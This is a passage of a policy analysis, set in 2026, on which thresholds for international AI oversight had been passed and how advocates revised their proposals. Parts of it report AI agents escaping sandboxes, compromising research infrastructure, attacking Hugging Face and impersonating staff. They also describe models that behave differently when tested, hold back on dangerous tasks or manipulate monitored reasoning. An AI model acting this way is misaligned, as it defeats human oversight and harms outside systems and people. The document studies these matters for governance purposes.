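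Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against relying on loss alone, which Pachocki had not proposed. Pachocki had acknowledged that loss misses advances outside pretraining and wanted limits based on "other measurements" as well. They disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss, and neither has given a value at which a company should stop.

### What capability tests catch

A capability test measures the finished model, so it includes the effects of reinforcement learning, software tools and long reasoning. It also catches a capable model that took little compute to train. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that nobody can tell from perplexity what an AI agent will do when given access to an online service. Testers can find out by giving the agent access to an isolated copy of the service and checking whether it stays within its permissions.

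The most realistic tests include people. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a simulation in which novices attempt a core sequence of steps in a biological attack, some with an AI model and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps, a quantity that Altman's biological threshold left undefined in 2023. Suppose 9 of 20 novices succeed with the model and 4 of 20 without it. Even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. A government would want a larger trial before restricting a product on this evidence, and the company might have a new model by the time that trial ended.

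Most companies rely partly on benchmarks, which are quicker. A benchmark stops distinguishing well between models when they score near the top of its scale, which testers call saturation. If last year's model answered 97% of the questions and this year's answers 98%, the new model might be slightly better or vastly better. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that this undermines company safety policies, because developers justify releases partly by showing that a model's abilities do not exceed some level. A saturated test can still prove that a model has passed a low threshold, but not that it remains below a higher one, which a developer wanting to avoid inspection would need to prove.

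One suggested remedy is to test AI on problems that nobody has solved, such as open questions in mathematics. Such tests are hard to saturate, but a poor result is difficult to interpret because the problem may be beyond both people and machines. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's review of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. An agency would need to measure these abilities if its trigger were recursive self-improvement.

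Even before benchmarks saturate, their scores usually give only a ranking. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that a small gain on a benchmark could be a large gain in ability, or the reverse. A ranking is enough for a threshold, but not for OpenAI's ideas of limiting how fast capability grows each year or how far AI gets ahead of people.

### Models that can do more than they show

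Testers can also underestimate a model if they fail to draw out its best work, a process called elicitation. A model may do badly with a plain question but well with better instructions, tools and software that lets it check its work. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* treats the difference as large enough to warrant separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on the same benchmarks.

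Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If a model breaks into a test system 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An official who sees only the 20% figure may underestimate how useful the model would be to a criminal who can keep trying.

The time a model has to reason also matters, perhaps more for some models than others. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output. They offered this as a possible reason why OpenAI's loss shows a sudden acceleration in 2026 while two capability indices do not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This is still only a hypothesis, but if it is right, how two models rank could depend on how long testers let them reason.

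The most troubling weakness is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are testing or training them, and the main methods of checking their behaviour to get worse. A model that holds back on a dangerous task would appear to be below the threshold, and one that behaves well only when observed would pass a safety test and might misbehave afterwards. Compute avoids this problem because a model cannot change how many operations its training took. Loss is probably less affected than capability tests, since testers read off the probabilities that a raw model assigns to ordinary text.

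### What an outside inspector could check

An agency could combine the measures by using compute to decide which developers to watch, loss to follow a training run, and capability tests to decide whether a model needs restrictions. Each measure would require a different kind of access.

To measure compute, inspectors could start by counting chips. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and does useful work 40% of the time completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A data centre with 10,000 such chips would need a month to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and ten months to reach 10²⁶. Chip counts and electricity records would therefore give inspectors an upper limit on the compute a site could have used for training. They would need the company's records of what its chips were doing to learn how much went into one model. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because a model practising tasks generates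 text much as it does when serving customers, so the company could claim that a cluster was serving customers when it was training a model.

To measure perplexity, inspectors would need the raw model from before RL and a text written after its training data ended. Running a million tokens through a model with 200 billion parameters takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, only one thirty-millionth of the compute in the earlier training example. Inspectors would have more difficulty making sure that the company has handed over the model it uses and has not deliberately worsened the score. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to bring out any hidden ability. However, a company may regard that code as its most valuable secret.

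To test capabilities, inspectors would bring their own secret tasks. They would need a version of the model without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. They would also need tools and computing as good as the company's own, or they would underestimate the model. A failed task would be weak evidence of inability unless they had tried hard to get the model's best performance.

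Inspectors would also have to test models that the public cannot use. The data Kaplan published in December included three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November one scored well above the best model the company had released, according to 机器之心. To measure how much such a model was speeding up Anthropic's research, as Kaplan proposes, an inspector would need not only full access to the model but also to know which experiments it had designed and run, and how long the staff would have taken without it.

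## Which named thresholds AI had passed by December 2026

There is no agreed measure for the conditions that advocates named, so this section roughly compares their wording with what AI had done by the first week of December 2026. The table marks a condition "passed" if the evidence fits the ordinary sense of the words, and "partly passed" if it fits one reasonable reading but not another.

| Condition | Who named it | Status |
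|---|---|---|
| More capable than models already shown to be safe | Altman, June 2023 | Passed |
| Persuading, manipulating or influencing people | Altman, May 2023 | Passed |
| Training compute above 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ FLOP | Scher and colleagues (10²⁴), Belfield (10²⁶) | Passed |
| AI speeding up AI development | OpenAI, June 2026 | Passed |
| Better than experts in most fields | OpenAI, May 2023 | Partly passed |
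| A training computer costing over $10 billion | Altman, May 2024 | Partly passed |
| Help with creating novel biological agents | Altman, May 2023 | Partly passed |
| Acting outside human control | Altman, May 2023; UN Advisory Body, September 2024 | Partly passed |
| A training computer costing over $100 billion | Altman, May 2024 | Not passed |
| Making and using a bioweapon autonomously | Altman, May 2024 | Not passed, on public evidence |
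| AGI with all human cognitive abilities | Hassabis, 2025 and 2026 | Not passed |
| Fully autonomous self-improvement | OpenAI, September 2026 | Not passed |
| The output of one of the largest corporations | OpenAI, May 2023 | Too vague to judge |
| Risks "more serious, and more concentrated" | UN Advisory Body, September 2024 | Too vague to judge |

The rows on expert skill and corporate output come from OpenAI's 2023 forecast for the following decade. OpenAI's leaders did not make reaching those levels a condition for inspection, but the forecast is their most concrete description of the systems they had in mind.

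Altman's test of June 2023 is the easiest to settle, because it only compares a model with earlier ones. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released around the start of September 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. A defender of the original wording could reply that once a developer has shown Astra is safe, it becomes the new baseline, and only a still more capable model would need a licence.

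### Expert skill in most fields

AI has most clearly passed expert level in mathematics. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult problems, according to Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers. AI has also produced new mathematics. OpenAI announced results on long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity. In November it released an efficient algorithm for linear programming, the task of finding the best plan under linear constraints. The number of steps the algorithm takes does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. The researcher Sophie Huiberts counts finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in optimisation. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared the same month. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems, which Hassabis had expected AI to start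 solving "soon".

Ordinary mathematicians are also using AI much more. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, authors acknowledged AI in 4% of mathematics preprints in April 2026 and 25% in August. In 6% of the August papers, they credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

The medical evidence comes from simulated cases. In a study published in *Science* in October, Microsoft had its MAI-DxO system and a group of general physicians diagnose patients by asking questions and ordering tests. The physicians had reference materials. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The differences are large, but a hospital would send many of the hardest cases to a specialist, and diagnosis is only part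 of a doctor's work.

Results in software and office work are mixed. Latent Space's testers ran more than 20 billion tokens through Astra on practical tasks and judged it a fully capable AI engineer. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes a task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. But Epoch AI tested six models, including the later GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on real tasks from its own work. It reports in *Our latest work* that none met the standard it sets for employees.

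OpenAI's 2023 forecast was about "most" fields, but OpenAI did not list them. AI would do well if the fields were university subjects, but badly if they were occupations that included nurses, electricians and trial lawyers. Someone could therefore accept every result in mathematics and still say that AI has not passed experts in most fields.

Whether AI has reached AGI also depends on the definition. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AGI was here when Astra came out, according to Latent Space. Hassabis's definition requires all the cognitive abilities people have, and the best models evidently lack some that Epoch AI's employees have. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would not pass his relativity test either, since Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. But he wanted international action when AGI was near, and it was near by his own forecasts.

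### The output of a large corporation

Testing OpenAI's comparison with a corporation requires a definition of output. Revenue is misleading, because a retailer with $600 billion in sales may pay $450 billion of that to suppliers. The retailer's own contribution is the remaining $150 billion, which economists call value added.

It is also hard to divide the credit between AI and the people who use it. If a lawyer using an AI model takes six hours to draft a contract that used to take ten, one could credit the model with the four hours saved or with most of the draft. There is no agreed rule for dividing the credit.

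The answer also depends on whether one adds together everything AI does. If AI saved 500 million people one hour a week, that would equal the work of 12.5 million full-time employees, more than any company has. By that count, AI might already have passed the threshold. But OpenAI's leaders were arguably describing systems that do the work themselves, and Epoch AI's test suggests that the best models cannot yet replace even one Epoch employee.

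An AI company's spending is easier to find out than its output. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. A very large corporation spends on that scale, but the figure does not show how much useful work the computing produced.

### Training compute

In its latest count, from about June 2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, developers announced about two such models a month during 2024. If they kept to that rate, the total would have been near 70 by December 2026. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

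Far fewer models have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in Belfield's proposal and California's law. Only two on the list have estimates that high:

- Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and is clearly over.
- Claude Opus 4 has an estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶, but Epoch AI gives a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so it could be on either side.

Grok 4 came later and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In September 2026, Epoch AI still described it as the largest known training run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) had projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. The actual number may be towards the lower end, since Anthropic's chief architect said that most of the company's 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP.

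Most of these figures are estimates, because developers rarely publish their training compute. Where details are missing, Epoch AI often infers the compute from a model's benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Gemini 1.5 Pro, listed at 1.6 × 10²⁵, could therefore have been under the European threshold of 10²⁵. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were below that threshold but could not rule out that they were above it. For the least certain entries in its database, the 90% range runs from 1/31 of the estimate to 31 times the estimate, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*.

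The record for the largest known training run has hardly moved since Grok-3 appeared in February 2025. If it had followed Epoch AI's long-run trend of fivefold growth a year, it would have reached about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, twelve times the figure for Grok 4. Companies may have done larger runs without disclosing them, but they also had reasons not to do them. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI would probably have had to use about half of its chips for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible" when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

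AI has therefore passed every fixed compute limit that the advocates named. Belfield could still argue that his threshold was meant to rise so that it covered only the few largest runs, and at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP it would cover one or two. OpenAI's 2023 proposal never gave a number, so this finding doesn't apply to it.

### The price of the training computer

Altman's $10 billion and $100 billion figures referred to the computer a developer uses to train a model. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of individual data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. The figures below come from its *AI data centers updates* and *Colossus 2*.

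| Site | Date of estimate | Power for computing | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | October 2026 | 1,037 MW | $39.3 billion |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | August 2026 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | November 2026 | 824 MW | $31.2 billion |

All three cost more than three times Altman's lower figure, and each cost about $38 million a megawatt. Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW by the end of November, which would cost about $47 billion at that price.

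No site is yet near Altman's higher figure of $100 billion. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. At the same price per megawatt, it would cost about $86 billion.

Whether AI had passed the lower figure is less certain than the table suggests, because a data centre can do many jobs at once. Epoch AI warns that a whole site does not necessarily work on a single training run, and three companies (Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI) share Colossus 2. At that site's price, $10 billion buys computing equal to about 310,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If those chips did useful work 40% of the time and trained one model for three months, they would complete about 10²⁷ FLOP, twice as much as the largest known training run. One could fairly say that computers of this price exist,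 but that nobody has publicly shown that a developer used $10 billion worth of hardware to train one model.

### Help with biological weapons

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, which are meant for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give that much help, but could no longer rule it out. In one of Anthropic's trials, people with access to the model scored 63% on written plans for acquiring a biological weapon, while people with only the internet scored 25%. In July, OpenAI put its ChatGPT agent in the "High" category for biological and chemical risk, also as a precaution.

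Two definitions in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework matter for Altman's threshold. A model is "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help with creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process without human intervention when connected to the right equipment.

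In 2023, Altman spoke of help with creating "novel" biological agents, which is closer to Critical than to High. A defender could therefore argue that the 2025 classifications concern an easier task than the one he named. They could add that a classification made as a precaution does not measure what a model can do, and that a good written plan does not show that anyone could carry it out in a laboratory. But Altman also said in 2024 that a "reasonable chance" of such a threat should be enough for testing, and a developer that cannot rule out a danger has come close to admitting a reasonable chance of it.

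His 2024 example, an AI that autonomously designs and deploys a biological weapon, was more extreme. The 2025 classifications are not evidence that AI has reached that point. Still, Kahn reports that Pachocki said in September 2026 that the risk of AI helping to engineer pathogens was growing.

### Persuasion

By the summer of 2026, AI had passed Altman's persuasion threshold against strong human competition. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, published in June, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result matters more because Altman's threshold covered behaviour as well as beliefs, and people agree with an argument more readily than they give money.

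Covert influence seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. In November, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla published an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved them by 21 points.

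A defender could say that Altman was worried about manipulation, and that AI that succeeds mainly by arguing openly is doing what any good campaigner does. The 1-point result supports that view for this kind of covert influence on this kind of subject, but it does not rule out manipulation by other means, such as false images. Epoch AI found that American adults correctly identified pictures from recent AI models only 54% of the time, close to chance, compared with 71% for early Midjourney models.

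Even a 1-point change could matter in a close election if a company caused it across millions of users, and Altman did not say how large the effect had to be.

### Agents outside human control

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began when a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026), an OpenAI employee giving a personal view, wrote that agents had acted beyond their assigned tasks and built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators had not expected or authorised.

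OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes the company's response after it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. Some other research resumed under stronger controls.

More restrictions followed on 7 August, when early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyber abilities. Over the next week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but computing for other models rose by 17.2%, replacing about 85% of what Astra had lost. The restrictions therefore did little to reduce total training, because researchers found other uses for the chips. An international agency that ordered a slowdown would have to decide whether it applied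 to one model or to the whole company.

OpenAI's September pause in training and testing its most capable models was a separate event. Constantin reports that it followed an agent's escape from a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. Kahn mentions another incident, which OpenAI had not disclosed and which became public around the same time, in which a different group of the company's agents took over a page on a German wiki. In October, agents other than OpenAI's probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff during an evaluation by a company called Trajectory Labs, but they did not obtain private data.

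These incidents come close to meeting several of the named conditions. Altman's 2023 test was whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control. The published accounts describe agents leaving their sandboxes and attacking other systems, but not models setting themselves up on other machines. If an escaped agent still depends on a model running on the developer's computers, the developer can switch it off, but a model that had copied its weights to other machines would keep running.

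One of the UN advisers' thresholds was the prospect of systems that people "cannot control or contain". Containment failed more than once in 2026, but control did not fail completely, since OpenAI was able to shut down its training service and pause its models. Another threshold was the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to an owner. These incidents do not meet it, because someone traced the agents to a company in each case.

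A defender could therefore argue that people still had the final say; however, they had less warning than before. According to Kahn, Astra can manipulate the written reasoning that developers monitor for misbehaviour, and some models can now complete complex tasks without writing out their reasoning. Pachocki wrote that developers' ability to rely on such monitoring was "progressively diminishing". OpenAI would base its first limit on whether people can still monitor models, but Pachocki did not say how weak monitoring would have to be to reach that limit.

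### Recursive self-improvement

AI has passed the threshold under OpenAI's wider definition of June 2026, which covers any acceleration of AI development by AI. According to the September report, agents at OpenAI worked fewer total hours than its research staff before June 2026. By mid-August, they did 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Kahn described this as more than three days of research "output", but the figure measures how long agents ran, not what they achieved.

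OpenAI researchers' use of AI is still growing fast. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices in mid-August, and $2,400 a day according to the company's next report, in November. This roughly matches Epoch AI's estimate that spending was doubling every month. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

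OpenAI's November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), measures results as well as use. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

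The 46% applies only to tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so it does not mean that AI can do 46% of all research. Agents were also far from independent. If a project needed five such tasks in a row, and success on each did not depend on the others, agents would finish all five unaided about 2% of the time. The September report found that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and left out uncertain cases.

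Anthropic instead measured the share of its AI research and development that Claude led, and estimated that it rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Even if the true figure were half as high, it would be a large increase in six months. Kinniment and colleagues, working outside the AI companies, tested publicly available models and also found that abilities useful for AI research were improving rapidly.

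OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, had told The Information in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. OpenAI's definition gives no success rate, so a system could meet it while failing more than half of the shorter tasks.

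None of this amounts to the fully autonomous self-improvement that Lehane said in September "is not happening today". OpenAI's figures support his claim. When the company sorted its agents' work into six stages of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, high-level planning made up a minimal part of what the agents wrote. People still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to train larger models or release them.

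Those remaining human tasks also limit how much faster research can go. OpenAI expects computing and the work that is hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks. If people spend a fifth of a project on decisions and judgement, the project can go at most five times as fast, even if agents finish everything else instantly. A defender of a high threshold could therefore argue that AI is still a powerful tool for researchers. The limit disappears if agents take over the decisions too. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

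Altman's 2024 threshold is lower than full autonomy, since he wanted international testing for models with "a reasonable chance" of self-improvement. OpenAI wrote in September that it was making progress towards such improvement and did "not yet know how to safely get all the way". A developer working towards an ability presumably thinks it has a reasonable chance of achieving it. One could object that the threshold applies to individual models, and that a model needing help with half of an afternoon's work does not meet it. Altman did not say how large a chance he considered reasonable.

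## Restated, moved or dropped: comparing the later statements with the first

By December 2026, AI had met several of the conditions the advocates had named, at least on a reasonable reading. Advocates who had asked for an IAEA-style agency under those conditions could stand by the request or change it. There are four possible outcomes:

- Restated: the advocate gives the same condition and the same powers.
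- Moved: the advocate gives a new condition, or a higher value for the old one.
- Weakened: the condition is the same, but the powers are smaller.
- Dropped: the advocate no longer asks for oversight of this kind.

Someone who changes both the condition and the powers counts as having moved, so the table lists the powers separately.

| Advocate | First condition | First powers | Latest condition | Latest powers | Outcome |
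|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and OpenAI, May 2023 and November 2026 | A project passes an unspecified capability or compute threshold | An international authority inspects, requires audits and restricts deployment | AI reaches a limit set relative to people; the first depends on whether people can still monitor it | Companies stop at each limit until they show enough safeguards; no enforcer named | Moved |
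| Hassabis, early 2025 and July 2026 | AGI is close | An international agency monitors unsafe projects | A model reaches certain benchmark scores | A US body tests models, could later bar failures from the US market and might coordinate a slowdown | Moved |
| Guterres, June 2023 and November 2026 | None | Those of an agency "inspired by" the IAEA | None | "Credible and independent oversight" in an unspecified form | Weakened |
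| Anthropic, June and November 2026 | Its closest rivals verifiably stop too | A slowdown or short pause | AI approaches full recursive self-improvement | Audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits, set by law | Moved |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | A ban, with inspectors | One document | One document | Not applicable |
| Belfield, 2025 | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | National rules, checked by an international agency | One document | One document | Not applicable |

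OpenAI's threshold counts as "moved" because the first version measured only the AI or the resources behind it, while the latest also depends on what people can understand and monitor. The oversight powers OpenAI proposed also shrank, since the November principles include no international authority. The threshold would count as "dropped" if the comparison ended with Altman's Senate testimony in May 2025, which proposed neither a threshold nor an agency. He proposed the agency again in February 2026, without a condition.

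Hassabis's first interview on the subject, in October 2023, named no condition, so the table starts with his fuller proposal of early 2025. His July plan changed the condition for oversight from a forecast about AGI to a test score. The new body it proposed could do more than monitor a model that failed the test, but only in one country. In October 2026, as DeepMind's chairman, Hassabis said that regulation had to be balanced against the opportunities of AI, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026). The July plan remains his latest detailed position.

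Guterres is a borderline case between weakened and dropped. He named no threshold in 2023 or in 2026, so only the powers he asks for can have changed. He no longer asks for an agency by name, but he still asks for "independent oversight" within a multilateral framework, which is more than the scientific panel and the policy dialogue that governments have given him. According to Brookings, the first session of that dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, was the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN member states. Governments could negotiate a threshold there, though nothing obliges them to.

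Within five months, Anthropic went from wanting the option of a pause to asking for legislation. The new request is in some ways stronger, because a law would bind Anthropic whether or not its rivals stopped.

The two research proposals are single documents, so neither can be classed as restated, moved or dropped. Both also provide for changes to their numbers, so a lower ban threshold under the MIRI team's treaty or a higher figure under Belfield's plan would follow the original proposal, not revise it. A company that raises its threshold without having said in advance when it would do so is revising its original position.

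### OpenAI: the first step of the plan, or a smaller plan

On a favourable reading, OpenAI has broken no promise, even though there is no agency in 2026. In 2023 its leaders wanted the agency for superintelligence projects and exempted systems far below that level. OpenAI also expected the agency to come last, after voluntary steps by companies and then national rules.

Much of what OpenAI did in 2026 fits that order. It began working with its rivals on a standards body and asked Congress to require testing. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, presented laws in California, New York and Illinois as a route to a national standard, and that standard as groundwork for "a US-led global framework". Altman and Pachocki still wanted an international organisation "ultimately". Even the November limits have a precedent in the 2023 post, which suggested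 that companies could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year.

Critics can answer that OpenAI also weakened the powers it proposed for national oversight, where it cannot say that it is too early to act. In 2023, Altman wanted an American licensing requirement, which he thought would become necessary on the way to AGI. By June 2026, when models were much more capable, OpenAI was proposing a federal evaluator that could not block a release.

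The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed each provision of the June blueprint and found further gaps. For example, the blueprint doesn't define "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability depend on the term.

The institute was most concerned about the order of events. OpenAI wants federal law to adopt parts of the state laws and then override them. Congress could override them in one vote, while methods for testing models might take years to develop. If the federal law took effect in 2027 and the tests were ready in 2029, developers might spend two years under weaker obligations than they have now. Such a first step could leave the United States further from the 2023 plan.

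The favourable reading is convincing for the international agency, which OpenAI never promised by a particular date, but much weaker for the licence. OpenAI's president said AGI had arrived when GPT-6 Astra came out, which weakens the argument that AI is still not close enough to AGI for the 2023 proposal to apply. The company has not explained why a licence that seemed necessary on the way to AGI is unnecessary now.

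### Hassabis: a stage towards an international agency, or a substitute

Commentators disagreed about what Hassabis had asked for in July. Kellerman, in *AI*, pointed out that he had not suggested an international regulator. She called his plan "entirely American" and thought he chose it because global cooperation is so difficult. The Michael Dukakis Institute, in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Calls for a U.S.-Led Global AI Watchdog*, described the same plan as a call for "a global institution".

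Parts of the essay support the global reading. Hassabis called the American effort a "starting point" for shared international standards, and his rules would cover frontier models from any country, so a developer in Paris that wanted American customers would have to pass the same tests as one in California. Hassabis had also briefed European officials before he published, according to Axios, and had reportedly compared the body to the IAEA in private.

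But an American body may be hard to turn into an international one. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy expected allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American organisation judge international standards. They also warned that its findings would soon become national security secrets, and that its early access to every leading model would make it a prime target for spies.

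Suppose the body's testers find that a new model can disable a controller used in power stations across Europe. European governments would urgently need to know, but the US government might classify the finding to keep it from attackers. The IAEA, by contrast, reports breaches to all its members. A body that cannot share its findings with foreign partners would struggle to become their inspectorate, and the problem would get worse as it gathered more secrets.

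Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy proposed reducing some of these conflicts by separating the people who define what "safe" means from those who build the testing tools and those who evaluate models. AI companies could pay for the tools but not for the work of defining safety. This division might also help the body become international, since several countries could write the definitions together while each kept its most sensitive tests secret.

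As written, the body Hassabis proposed in July would be a substitute for an IAEA-style agency. At Davos in January 2026, he said that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be useless unless the rest of the world agreed to at least minimum standards. The July body could coordinate a slowdown only among laboratories that accepted its authority. It would also have no inspectors to look for unsafe projects abroad, which was the job he had given the IAEA-style agency. The plan could become a stage towards such an agency, but Hassabis set no date or procedure for adding inspectors.

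### Whether newer models changed their minds

One explanation for the changes is that the advocates learned more as models improved. If so, they should have changed their requests after surprising results, mostly in favour of more oversight. Several did in 2026. Hassabis published his plan after a scare over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Lehane said a jump in what OpenAI's models could do had led the company to support bills it had declined to endorse. OpenAI tied its first limit to monitoring while its chief scientist was warning that monitoring had become less reliable.

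Altman's change in 2025 is an exception. Models had improved a great deal since his first Senate appearance, yet he asked for less at his second. He told the senators he increasingly feared that policy would go too far. The use of ChatGPT by hundreds of millions of people without a catastrophe might also have reassured him, but he had wanted the licence for later models, not for GPT-4, and two months after the second hearing OpenAI put one of its products in its "High" risk category for biology as a precaution.

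Newer models are also a better explanation for the changes in the conditions for oversight than for the changes in the agency's powers. A model's escape from a test environment is a good reason to base a limit on whether people can monitor AI, but it is hard to see how it could persuade anyone that licences are unnecessary.

### The US government's position in 2026

The Trump administration rejected international regulation in 2026 while repeatedly intervening in the release of American models. In June, an overnight export-control order froze Anthropic's best models. OpenAI later agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, then released it publicly after testing with the Commerce Department. Axios reported that the administration publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but that officials privately admitted a completely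 hands-off approach could not last.

By mid-July, the White House was reviewing a plan for a body like the one Hassabis had proposed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan.

On 14 September, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 22 September, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. He said the country was leading China "by a lot" and would keep its lead, but also promised to be "very careful", according to ABC News. The same day, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, Stan reports.

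His rejection of global rules did not rule out talks with a single rival. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) described tentative American contacts with China over AI, including a possible hotline to prevent misunderstandings. A hotline could help after an incident like the Hugging Face attack, but it would not give either country the right to inspect the other's laboratories.

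On 29 September, a week after his UN speech, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The name is misleading to readers of OpenAI's 2023 post. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for AI in general. The Accord therefore deals with existing AI companies, rather than applying only once machines are far more capable than people.

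The administration added deadlines on 3 December. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors should be in place a month before they have common standards to apply.

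In 2023, OpenAI's leaders wanted an international authority that could require audits, among other powers. The Accord introduces audits earlier than that plan required, because it lists companies by name and needs no threshold. But participation is voluntary, the companies hire their own auditors, and no foreign government has a role. A company that starts training a frontier model in 2027 would be outside the Accord until it signed, however dangerous its model was.

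Trump softened his tone in November but did not accept binding rules. He said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Two weeks later, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

#### How far politics explains the changes

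The best evidence for the political explanation is what happened to Hassabis's standards body. The companies planned to go ahead without federal oversight only after a draft executive order stalled. The main change in the meantime was in what the administration would support. The companies' models had not become safer, and their commercial interests were the same.

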